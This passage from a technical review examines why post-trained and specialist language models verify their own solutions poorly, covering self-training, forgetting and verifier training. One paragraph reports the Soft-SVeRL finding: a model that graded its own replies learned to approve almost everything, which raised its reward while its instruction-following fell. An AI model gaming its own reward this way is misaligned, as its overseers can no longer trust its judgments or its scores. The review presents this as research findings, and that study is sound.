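The comparison on other families' answers comes closer to using a fixed set, but about a fifth of the solvers still differ between the base and trained checkers' tests. The study treats base and post-trained Qwen3 as separate families, so it tests base checkers on answers from trained Qwen3 models and trained checkers on answers from base Qwen3 models. The base models' errors are probably easier to catch, which would make the trained checkers look somewhat better than they are.

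Discarded outputs may also affect the comparison. The researchers dropped every output without a boxed answer, and base models are less used to following such instructions. Reasoning models can also lose outputs because the limit of 8,192 tokens would cut off some of their longest solutions, probably to the hardest problems. The base and trained models' scores may therefore come from different mixes of easy and hard problems. This makes the size of the changes uncertain, but it doesn't obviously explain why the trained models did worse on their own answers and better on answers from other model families.

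### Solutions that look alike

Lu and colleagues suspected that models favor answers that resemble their own. To test this, they measured the average similarity between solutions from each pair of 12 post-trained models, using a text-embedding model, which turns similar texts into similar lists of numbers. Both within and across model families, the checker accepted more of the solver's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose, while within families the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

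A repeat of the analysis used a different measure of similarity, the probability that the checker assigned to the solver's text. Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so the measure subtracted each solver's average across all the checkers. False acceptance again rose with similarity, and gain across families again fell.

The pattern is convincing as a practical guide to choosing a checker, but less convincing as an explanation. The 132 pairs come from only 12 models, so they are far from independent. Models that write alike may also make the same mistakes, and similar wording would then be a sign of shared errors rather than a cause of leniency. A checker that works through a problem and reaches the same wrong answer will accept that answer however it is worded.

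### Do models that check as they solve leave less to catch?

Lu and colleagues offer another explanation, that strong reasoning models already check their work while solving problems, leaving few errors for a second check by the same model to find. On this account, training doesn't harm checking. The phrase counts for Qwen3 fit this, since 96% of its outputs contained wording such as "let me check".

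If a model fixes the mistakes it can recognize, the ones that remain are those that look correct to it, and it will accept most of them when it checks again. This would explain most of the results. The model's false acceptance rate on its own answers would rise and its gain from checking would fall, even if its judgment stayed the same. It would still check other models' answers well, because it hasn't already screened their mistakes.

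The Qwen2.5 results, however, don't fit this explanation. Those models hardly ever used such phrases, yet post-training also made them accept more of their own wrong answers and reduced their gain. Something else must be responsible, at least in that series. The remaining errors may just have been harder, or the models may have become more biased towards their own way of reasoning.

It is also unclear how much checking the phrases represent. An output counted if it contained a single "wait" or "mistake", so longer outputs had more chances to count. *Learning to Self-Verify* cites research suggesting that many of these apparent checks have little effect on the final answer. If so, they would remove few errors and couldn't explain much of the fall in gain.

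A better test would stop a model from checking its work while it solves problems, then see whether self-checking afterward becomes useful again. Qwen3 would work for this because users can turn off its long reasoning. A tester could collect its answers with reasoning off, then have it judge them with reasoning on. If self-checking produced a gain again, that would support the explanation. The weaker answers would also contain errors that are easier to catch, so the tester would need to compare this gain with the gain from another checker on the same answers.

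### The generation-verification gap

Lu and colleagues found the smallest self-checking gains in the strongest model families, while Song and colleagues had reported that self-checking becomes more useful with more pretraining. Both findings can be right, because Song and colleagues tested only base models to exclude the effects of post-training. Pretraining may build an ability to judge work, which post-training then partly uses up.

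Song and colleagues measured how useful checking is with the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers after filtering − accuracy of all the answers.

In their example, a model answers one problem five times and is right three times, an accuracy of 60%. The checker accepts three answers, two of which are right, so accuracy among the accepted answers is 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 points. With many problems, they filter the answers to each problem separately and then average the results.

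Verifier gain is nearly the same quantity as the generation-verification gap, but it pools the accepted answers from all the problems. Suppose a solver is right 90% of the time on an easy problem and 10% of the time on a hard one. A checker accepts every answer to the easy problem and a random half of the answers to the hard one. About 63% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 50% of all answers, so the verifier gain is 13 points. The generation-verification gap is zero, because the checker doesn't help choose between answers to either problem. Some of the gains that Lu and colleagues found could also come from recognizing hard problems. But they showed that verifier gain predicts fairly well which pairs of models improve most when the solver retries up to ten times.

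### Why the gap closes during self-training

In self-training, a model writes answers, judges them, and trains on the ones it accepted. Song and colleagues ran several rounds of this with Qwen-1.5 models on grade-school mathematics. They measured the gap in accuracy between the answers a model accepted and all the answers it wrote. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. When the researchers took the verdict from the probability of the word "Correct", without letting the model reason first, the gap was close to zero after one round.

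Formatting affected the results of this experiment too. After one round, the 7B and 14B models had gained more accuracy than the gap, which is the most that filtering could have added. Song and colleagues traced the extra gain to the models learning to put their answers where the scoring program looked for them.

The gap can close without the model becoming a worse judge. Suppose a model writes 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, and accepts 540 of the right ones and 120 of the wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 60% to 82%. The model is then trained until it writes only the kinds of answers it accepted. If it judges as it did before, it will give the same verdicts on the original 1,000 answers, but it will accept everything it now writes. The gap will be zero, and its false acceptance rate on its own answers will have risen from 30% to 100%.

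Another of their experiments confirms that the gap depends heavily on the solver. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, was the checker each time. Filtering by its judgments raised accuracy by 24.9 points on the smallest model's answers, 11.5 points on the 7B model's answers, and only 2.4 points on its own.

Self-training can still do lasting damage to a model's ability to solve problems. Song and colleagues tracked the share of problems that a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. Over the rounds of training, this share rose when the model had few attempts but fell when it had many, because its answers had become more consistent and less varied. Song and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't recognize rare correct answers, so training gradually removed them and may have led the model to settle on wrong ones.

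Later work suggests that the gains shrink even on tasks where checking is reliable and takes almost no effort. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) studied self-training on such tasks, running the process four times with different random seeds. It measured the best score the model could reach when a verifier selected from its attempts. On the easier problems, this score rose by an average of 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second; on the harder ones, it rose by 5.1 and then 2.8. The gains were smaller in the second round in all four runs.

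The source of the check still affects how long the gains last. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) trained models for five rounds on their own solutions to grade-school problems and tested them on MATH-500.

| Check on the training solutions | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 46.8% | 44.2% | 41.4% |
| Final answer | 45.5% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 46.2% |
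| Majority vote | 45.5% | 48.6% | 48.8% | 48.0% |
| Final answer and reasoning | 45.5% | 47.2% | 49.8% | 51.2% |

The model ended up worse than it started when its work wasn't checked. When its reasoning was checked, it was still improving in the fifth round, though by less each time. The test has only 500 problems, so differences of two or three points could be chance, but the difference of almost ten points between the first and last rows is too large to be.

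Training can also directly damage a model's ability to check work if its own verdicts determine its reward. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model judges whether its replies meet each item on a checklist and is rewarded according to those verdicts. Because the same parameters write and judge the replies, training can raise the reward either by improving the replies or by making the judge more lenient. Without safeguards, the model began to approve almost everything, and its score on following instructions fell by about 19 points over 400 steps. Its checking became worse, whereas in the example above the gap closed without any verdict changing.

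### A mathematical model of the closing gap

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes self-training with a pair of equations. It measures ability by uncertainty, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to its answers. S is the average uncertainty of the model's ordinary answers. V is the average uncertainty of answers that the model selects from several attempts, by discarding those it scores poorly and keeping the most probable of the rest. The gap is G = S − V.

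The equations assume that the gap drives improvement in both:

dS/dt = −α(kG − b)

dV/dt = −β(kG − b).

Here t is training time, α and β set how quickly S and V fall, and k and b describe how strongly the gap drives the change. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for the gap alone, with the solution

G(t) = b/k + (G₀ − b/k) e^(−k(α − β)t),

where G₀ is the gap at the start. If α is larger than β, the gap shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly, toward a limit of b/k. That limit can be above zero, so training may stall while selected answers are still better than ordinary ones.

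For example, if S starts at 10 and V at 6, with α = 0.2, β = 0.05, k = 1 and b = 1, then S falls toward 6 and V toward 5. The gap shrinks from 4 toward its limit of 1, and its distance from that limit halves about every 4.6 units of time.

Sun, Liang and colleagues fitted these curves to ten epochs of self-training with small Phi and Llama models. For Phi-4-mini, the curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. The model's accuracy at solving the training problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K.

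A good fit is only modest support for the theory, since many processes that level off look roughly exponential over ten points. The equations also don't explain why the gap shrinks, because the researchers assume that solving improves faster than checking. And they imply something hard to believe, that a model that starts out worse at solving, with the same V, would end up better at it. In the example, raising the starting value of S to 12 while V still starts at 6 makes S end at about 5.3 instead of 6.

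V is also a poor measure of judgment. Picking the most probable of several answers lowers the average uncertainty even if the model scores the answers at random, so a gap between S and V doesn't prove that the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

The same caution applies to Sun, Liang and colleagues' comparison of three versions of a one-billion-parameter model during self-training. The first had only general pretraining and fine-tuning, the second had extra pretraining on mathematics, and the third had also been through reinforcement learning. The first started with the largest gap and improved fastest, with a fitted α of 146.3, while the third had the smallest gap and an α of 16.0. The mathematical training had left the model less to gain from selecting its own answers, much as post-training did for Qwen. Testing whether it had also made the model a worse judge would require giving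 all three versions the same solutions to check.

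## How to find the cause of a loss

A specialist may check work badly for four main reasons, each with a different remedy. Specialist training may have overwritten something that checking depended on, in which case the model should have checked better before that training. The training may never have given the model practice at finding errors. It may have taught the model to solve every problem it receives, even when asked to judge a solution. Or the model may check other models' work well enough but too readily accept reasoning that resembles its own.

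More than one of these can be true of the same model, so telling them apart takes tests on which they predict different results.

### How new training overwrites old abilities

A language model doesn't keep each skill in its own set of weights. Each training step computes a gradient, the direction in which the loss on the new data rises fastest, and moves the weights a small distance the opposite way. Because old tasks use many of the same weights, their loss changes too, by approximately

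change in old loss ≈ −η (g_old · g_new),

where η is the size of the step, and g_old and g_new are the gradients of the two losses. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the step helps both tasks. If they are at right angles, the old task hardly changes. If they conflict, learning the new task damages the old one. For a model with two weights, gradients of (2, 1) for the new task and (−1, 0.5) for the old one, and η = 0.01, one step lowers the new loss by about 0.05 and raises the old loss by about 0.015. Nothing corrects the damage, because the old task isn't part of what the training measures. Over thousands of steps, the result can be catastrophic forgetting.

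Some of this damage is reversible. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, studied a simple memory that links subjects to facts, where each subject is a vector k. Training on new facts moves the model's internal representation of an old fact by an amount proportional to

−average of (k_new · k_old) δ_new,

where δ_new is the gradient of the error on a new fact. All the subject vectors have a component in common, so whatever the new facts' errors share pushes every old fact in the same direction. This hides the old facts but leaves them distinguishable from one another. The parts of the vectors that are specific to each subject push each old fact in a different direction, and this slowly destroys it.

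The same thing happened in a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Palit and colleagues trained it on two sets of invented biographies, then on biographies of new people whose details overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set fell sharply, partly recovered although none of its facts reappeared in training, and then slowly declined. Anyone who tested the model only at its low point would have concluded that the facts were gone.

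Specialist training might similarly hide a model's ability to check work, since nearly every example trains the model to write a solution. This is a guess, because Palit and colleagues studied only the recall of facts.

A developer can test for forgetting by having the finished specialist and the version saved before specialist training judge the same set of solutions. If the specialist is no less accurate, forgetting isn't the explanation. If it is less accurate, the developer can train another copy with some general examples mixed in, none of which involve judging a solution. According to the theory in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), a model loses old behavior when supervised fine-tuning uses only new data, but keeps it when old examples are mixed in. If the new copy kept its ability to check, that would suggest forgetting was the cause, although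 the general examples could also have helped by weakening a habit of solving everything, even when asked to check.

### Forgetting under supervised and reinforcement training

Supervised fine-tuning often causes large losses in general ability. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from and found that general scores fell by 33.2 points on average. The eight mathematics specialists improved from 11.3% to 56.0% on the 2024 AIME, but their IFEval scores fell from 71.3 to 52.7.

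Reinforcement learning seems to do less damage than supervised fine-tuning. Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2025) trained models on one task at a time, using either supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The tasks were instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the trained task and on a group of other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests.

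| Model and trained task | Fine-tuning, trained task | Fine-tuning, other tasks | GRPO, trained task | GRPO, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
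| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

The size of the loss depends on the training settings. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its own correct answers, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the models also learned less.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At the same accuracy on the new task, the versions trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. Both studies trace this to the model learning from its own current attempts. Models forgot roughly as little as with GRPO when trained with a method that rewarded correct attempts but never penalized wrong ones. A method that penalized wrong answers but used examples from another source caused about as much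 forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

Shenfeld and colleagues also propose a way to predict forgetting without testing any old task. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's answers have moved from the original model's:

KL = Σ p₀(y | x) log [p₀(y | x) / p(y | x)].

Here p₀ and p are the probabilities that the original and trained models give to answer y on problem x. The sum runs over all possible answers, and the result is averaged over problems from the new task.

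Suppose the original model solves a problem with algebra 60% of the time, solves it with a diagram 20% of the time, and gets it wrong 20% of the time. Rewarding any right answer might reduce errors to 2% and leave algebra three times as common as diagrams, for a divergence of 0.30. Fine-tuning on examples that all use diagrams might also reduce errors to 2%, but the model would use diagrams 96% of the time and algebra 2%. The divergence would be 2.19, about seven times as large for the same accuracy.

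Divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. For the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out the set of correct labels with the lowest possible divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than the training method. They say they can't explain why a larger divergence on a new task should damage old ones.

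Chen and colleagues report that the link didn't always hold in their experiments. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that forgetting depends on how far the model moves on the old tasks, and that movement on the new task is a good guide only when the old and new tasks are similar. They trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five tasks in sequence, including medical questions and navigation. Reinforcement learning did less damage than supervised fine-tuning, but three standard forms of it still lowered the model's average score on 11 outside benchmarks from 59.5 to between 50.9 and 53.1. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 44.9.

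None of these studies measured verification. The closest evidence is the experiment where 1,000 steps of GRPO on solving left three Qwen models' checking unchanged on average, which fits the pattern. But most specialists go through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so a loss could easily come from the earlier stage. A developer who saved the model after each stage can test both versions.

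### Low-rank training and cases with no measured forgetting

Developers train many specialist models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, the correction is the product of an m-by-r matrix and an r-by-n matrix, where the rank r is small. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-16 correction has about 131,000, or 0.8% as many.

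Such a limited correction often causes less forgetting, but the model may also learn less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results for BERT, a small older language model, trained on several tasks in turn. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and by 0.6 points with low-rank training. But final accuracy over all the tasks was higher with full fine-tuning, at 64.5% compared with 59.5% for low-rank training.

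*Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (Bashir, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) reports an encouraging result in German law. Bashir and colleagues used corrections of rank 16 to train Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions and answers generated from German statutes. Gemma's accuracy on open questions about the civil code rose from 36.8% to 76.4%, as graded by GPT-4.1. MMLU scores fell only slightly, from 71.6 to 71.0 for Gemma and from 68.1 to 67.1 for Llama. Bashir and colleagues conclude that the training caused no catastrophic forgetting.

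That conclusion covers only multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. The software they used usually scores such tests by comparing the probabilities of the options, so a model could do well even if it no longer followed instructions about how to answer. They didn't ask the models to check a legal answer. They also didn't try full fine-tuning on the same data, so the low-rank method may not be the reason for the result.

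A stable average can also hide a large loss in one area. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on LIMO, a small set of worked mathematics problems. The model's MMLU-Pro scores fell by 12.0% in engineering, 3.7% in law and 0.9% in mathematics. A model's ability to check work could likewise fall sharply while most of its general scores hold steady.

In *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to classify 200,000 financial headlines and found that its general abilities stayed close to the original model's. But they selected training runs that beat the original on every test, and luck probably helped some runs qualify, since the original model's own score on one test ranged from 48.0% to 56.6% over three attempts. Most of the selected runs used a low learning rate. The study shows that low-rank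 training can be harmless at some settings, but it doesn't show that it usually is.

*Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) notes that researchers have observed catastrophic forgetting under LoRA too. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) applied rank-16 training to Llama-3-8B, mostly on answers without reasoning, and the model became worse at solving grade-school problems step by step. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also got worse after fine-tuning, though losses across the study's tests tended to be smaller in the larger models. A model that checks an argument step by step could get worse in the same way.

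Inspecting the weights isn't enough to tell whether a specialist model has forgotten anything. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) compared medical models with the models they were fine-tuned from and found that the weights were very similar and that mostly the same internal units were active. Fine-tuning added new directions mainly in the feed-forward layers, which help store and retrieve information. In the attention layers, which move information between words, it mostly strengthened existing directions.

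Such small changes can still have a large effect. When Tanwar and colleagues removed the changes from a medical Llama model, its average score on ten medical tests fell from 72.4% to 25.3%. A medical Phi model's average fell only from 79.3% to 78.9%, perhaps because it had started from a model that could already follow instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that the size of the weight changes predicted forgetting poorly.

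### Missing practice

A specialist could be a poor checker without having lost any ability, because its training never required it to check work well. In reinforcement learning, even the penalty for failed attempts only teaches the model to avoid writing them, not to identify where they went wrong. A model trained mostly on correct solutions may also become biased toward judging solutions correct, and so accept nearly all of them.

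If this is the cause, the model's accuracy at checking a fixed set of solutions should stay level while its solving improves, and it should miss errors no matter who made them. If its checking accuracy fell clearly below the earlier version's, something else would also be wrong.

If a specialist checks work poorly because it lacks practice at giving verdicts, that practice should help quickly. It did for the Qwen models that trained only on judging, and for the 7B mathematics specialist retrained on marked steps. But an improvement doesn't prove that missing practice caused the gap between a specialist and a generalist, because practice might help any model. The tester should give both the same practice. If the specialist catches up, it probably lacked practice that the generalist had already had. If both improve equally, something else caused the gap.

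### A habit of solving everything

In specialist training, nearly every prompt is a problem and nearly every good reply solves it. The model may learn to reply to any prompt with a solution, which is a form of format specialization.

The clearest example comes from nutrition. Tang and colleagues trained three models to estimate the nutrients in a meal from a description of it. One of them replied to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value. On average, the original models recognized that a request wasn't about food 98.8% of the time, while the trained versions did so only 22.6% of the time. All the meal descriptions in training were in English, and when a request was in another language, the share of replies in that language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%.

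A mathematics specialist with this habit would answer a request for a verdict with a new solution. Constrained decoding can force it to give a verdict instead. If its verdicts are still poor, the habit isn't the only cause of the loss.

How a model is made to choose an answer affects its score. Before any training, the model that Ashkboos and colleagues used named the right type of headline 77% of the time when it wrote its own answer. When software instead compared the probabilities of all 35 labels, it ranked the right one first only 53% of the time. A low score from probabilities alone could therefore make a model's judgment look worse than it is.

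The habit can be harder to spot when the replies do contain verdicts, because the model may still be solving the problem and judging the work only by its answer. Sun and colleagues' method of changing only the final number is a good test for this.

### Accepting reasoning like its own

A model may accept its own errors because the wording is familiar or because it makes the same mistake again when checking. Specialist training could strengthen either effect by making the model's solutions more uniform.

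If this explanation is right, the specialist will miss more of its own errors than of other models' errors, even after adjusting for how many of each the generalist misses. A tester can find out whether specialist training created this weakness by repeating the comparison with the earlier version of the model judging its own answers.

A specialist may accept its own wrong solutions because the wording is familiar or because it holds the mistaken belief behind them. To test which, another model can rewrite the solutions in a different style, and a person can confirm that each error is still there. If the specialist now catches many more of the errors, the familiar wording was misleading it. If it still accepts the solutions, it probably holds the mistaken belief, and changing the style of the solutions it checks won't help.

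### What brief retraining can show

When an ability returns after very little training, the model probably hadn't lost it entirely. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" over existing abilities, which come back after a few steps of further training.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this with facts in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They taught a model details about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them, then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained the model on half of the original questions, and its accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100%. When they did the same after the training on new people had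 ended, accuracy returned to 96%. The retraining couldn't have taught the model the birthdays of people it didn't cover, so the model must have retained them.

Retraining a checker gives less clear evidence. Training on fifty marked solutions might either remind a model how to judge solutions or teach it how. Keeping the test solutions separate from the training ones doesn't show which happened, because checking is a general skill that carries over to new solutions. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) suggests that 50 to 100 examples are often enough to reverse an apparent loss, while real forgetting requires extensive retraining, but this is at best a rough guide for a checker.

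A better test uses retraining that can't teach the skill, such as training on random verdicts or on general instructions that never ask for a verdict. Zheng, Cai and colleagues found that training on even unrelated tasks could sometimes restore an old ability. If the model can check work again after such training, it almost certainly still had the ability. If it can't, the ability may be gone, or the training may have been the wrong kind to bring it back.

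If the only available data includes real verdicts, the tester needs a comparison. A developer who recorded how the model first learned to check can see whether it relearns much faster than it first learned. The tester can also give the same examples to a similar model that has always been a poor checker. If that model improves just as quickly, the examples are probably teaching the skill, and the specialist's recovery is only weak evidence of what it had kept.

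### Matching the pattern to a cause

Dealing with unreadable verdicts first makes sense because they can distort every other measurement. The remaining patterns can occur together, and each row gives the most likely cause, though others are possible.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Few readable verdicts | A habit of solving everything, or poor format compliance | Read the replies, try other prompts, then make the model choose a verdict after reasoning |
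| Readable verdicts, but it accepts nearly everything | Too little practice with wrong solutions | Compare acceptance rates at every cut-off to see whether the model is only too lenient |
| Misses errors mainly when the final answer is right | Solving the problem and comparing answers | Change only the final number and see whether the verdict flips |
| Misses errors mainly in its own work | Accepting reasoning like its own, or errors that are hard for any checker | Have the generalist judge the same answers, then rewrite them in another style |
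| Misses errors in everyone's work, but an earlier version caught them | Forgetting | Test the version saved after each training stage, then retrain briefly without real verdicts |
| Misses errors in everyone's work, and so did the earlier version | Missing practice | Give the specialist and the generalist the same practice at judging and compare their gains |

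## How to train a specialist that can also check

If a specialist checks badly because it lacks practice, the obvious remedy is to train it on checking. Developers then have to choose what the model practices on, when in training it practices, and what to reward. They also have to decide whether one model needs to both produce work and check it. A developer who only wants a checker can retrain a copy of the specialist, as Zheng and colleagues did with the 7B mathematics model, and it won't matter if the copy can no longer write solutions.

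### From scores to written verdicts

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI described an early recipe in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the solver, on grade-school math problems, had it write 100 solutions to each one, and labeled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. They then trained a separate model, the verifier, to predict those labels. For each new problem, the solver wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it scored highest. This helped about as much as making the solver 30 times larger.

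Cobbe and colleagues found that a verifier did better when it kept learning to write solutions than when it learned only to predict whether solutions were correct. Starting the verifier from the trained solver instead of the original GPT-3 model also helped slightly. So learning to solve problems doesn't have to weaken a model's ability to check solutions, at least when it practices judging them as well.

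These verifiers may not have checked the reasoning very closely. A small verifier paired with a large solver did much better than a large verifier paired with a small solver, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifiers often relied on rough cues. Results also got worse once the verifier had more than about 400 solutions to choose from, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

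Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained models to write the verdict as text. The model reads a problem, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and learns to continue with "Yes" or "No". The probability of "Yes" serves as the score. Because a verdict is now ordinary text, one model can learn both jobs from a mixture of examples:

total loss = loss on verdicts + λ × loss on correct solutions,

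where λ sets how much the solutions count. Zhang and colleagues used this mixture by default and say that each task can help with the other.

They also trained verifiers to reason before giving a verdict, which required examples of good reviews. Asking a model for reviews and keeping those with the right verdict worked poorly, because a guess is right half the time. They got better reviews by showing the model a reference solution as well. They left the reference solution out of the verifier's training examples, so the verifier learned to work without one.

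In one example, two streaming services cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for taking both. The solution being checked treats $10 as the price of the pair, so it arrives at $8 instead of $16. A conventional verifier scored this solution 0.999 out of 1, while the verifier that wrote out its reasoning scored it 0.0015.

When a 9-billion-parameter verifier chose among solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro, accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 73% to 93.4%. The verifier was trained only on grade-school problems, but it also raised accuracy on competition problems from 28% to 44.6%, so its ability to check solutions carried over to harder mathematics. Reproducing these results takes a lot of compute, because the verifier wrote 32 reviews of every solution and averaged the scores.

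### Building the practice material

Most developers now let the model in training write the solutions it will judge, and use a program to label them right or wrong. Most of these solutions are wrong early in training and right later, so *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* filters out unusable ones and balances right and wrong solutions in every batch. It also spreads the examples over many problems so that a few problems don't dominate.

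A model that sees only its own solutions may learn little about other models' mistakes. *JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) took eight solutions to each problem from the model being trained and eight from MiMo-7B, a reasoning model from Xiaomi. It kept problems that the models solved only some of the time, since these give wrong solutions that are nearly right. It also showed the judge only the final write-up, because the chain of thought is very long and full of distractions.

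Some solutions reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, as Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged, so labels based on final answers mark some bad arguments as correct. A checker trained on these labels can learn to approve such arguments.

Labeling programs also mark right answers as wrong when the answers are written in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; another version of *From Accuracy to Robustness*) tested three widely used programs. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they rejected about 14% of right answers. They rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger solvers. A model trained on these labels may learn to reject correct but unusual work.

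In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) found that one of these programs returned "False" whenever it crashed, so a software error looked like a wrong answer. They fixed this and removed every problem that had several parts, required a proof, or lacked a single numerical answer. That left 3,634 pairs of solutions to 628 mathematics problems.

Cleaning the data this way gives reliable labels only for work with a short answer that a program can check. Proofs, diagnoses and legal opinions need another source of labels. *FABSVer* reports that DeepSeekMath-V2's developers used human annotations to train the model both to verify proofs and to judge whether a verification was itself sound. This is probably both the most faithful and the most expensive approach for specialists that write arguments.

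### When to practice judging

A developer can put judging practice before solving practice, alternate between the two, or mix both into every training step. *Learning to Self-Verify* compares these schedules on its three Qwen2.5 models, with 1,000 training steps each. In the judging-first version, the model practiced judging for 400 steps and then solving for 600. In the alternating version, it practiced solving for a number of steps, then judging the solutions it had just written, and repeated the cycle. The table gives average solving accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

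| Model size | Solving only | Judging first | Alternating | Mixed in each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.6% | 22.7% | 21.1% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.1% | 29.4% | 28.5% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.7% | 40.3% | 37.2% |

Alternating gave the best solving score at every size, though by small margins. The poor result for mixed training at 7B depends on two very small tests. Compared with training on solving alone, mixed training lowered accuracy by 8.3 points on the 2025 AIME, which has 30 problems, and by 6.1 points on a 40-problem set from the AMC, another school competition. It raised accuracy by more than 2.5 points on the two larger sets, MATH500 and OlympiadBench.

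The paper reports gains in verification too, but its table of judging accuracy covers only the original models and the copies trained on a single task, not any of the combined schedules. These results therefore don't show which schedule works best for training a specialist that can also check work.

The judging-first version leaves the most doubt about whether the model can still check well, because its last 600 steps included no judging. Training on solving alone had left the same models' checking unchanged on average, which is mildly reassuring. Alternating seems safer, since the model keeps judging its latest solutions until near the end of training.

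Duo and colleagues tested the judging-first order on a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them at a time. After supervised fine-tuning, the model spent 145 steps judging solutions, with a reward for each correct verdict, and then 105 steps solving problems. They compared it with a copy that spent all 250 steps solving problems. They also trained one copy only to judge, and another on an equal mixture of both tasks and then on solving.

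| Further training | Mathematics | Tokens per mathematics solution | Five other tests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 22,600 | 74.5% | 80.6% |
| Solving only | 76.1% | 23,400 | 73.7% | 79.9% |
| Judging only | 75.9% | 22,400 | 77.8% | 85.9% |
| Judging, then solving | 79.8% | 14,800 | 78.1% | 86.4% |
| Mixed, then solving | 79.7% | 16,400 | 75.0% | 80.4% |

Training on judging first produced the best solver, and its solutions were much shorter. About half of its 3.7-point lead in mathematics comes from one contest with 30 problems, so the lead is less certain than the reduction in length.

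The IFEval scores, which are part of the average for the five other tests, may matter more for a specialist that has to give verdicts. IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions, and medical training had lowered some models' scores on it by more than 20 points. The score of the copy trained only on solving stayed level, while the two copies that began with only judging gained more than five points, and the gain remained after 105 steps of solving. Judging practice may help a specialist keep following format instructions, perhaps because the model has to do something with a problem other than solve it. But the copy trained on a mix of both tasks didn't gain. Duo and colleagues suggest that when a model practices both at once, the updates for one task can interfere with those for the other.

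Duo and colleagues also don't report how accurately any of these models judges solutions. During the solving stage, the judging-first model used words like "but" and "wait" less and less. They take this as a sign that the model now corrects itself before it writes anything down, but it could also mean that the model checks its work less. Having the finished model judge a fixed set of solutions would have helped settle this.

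### Rewarding confidence

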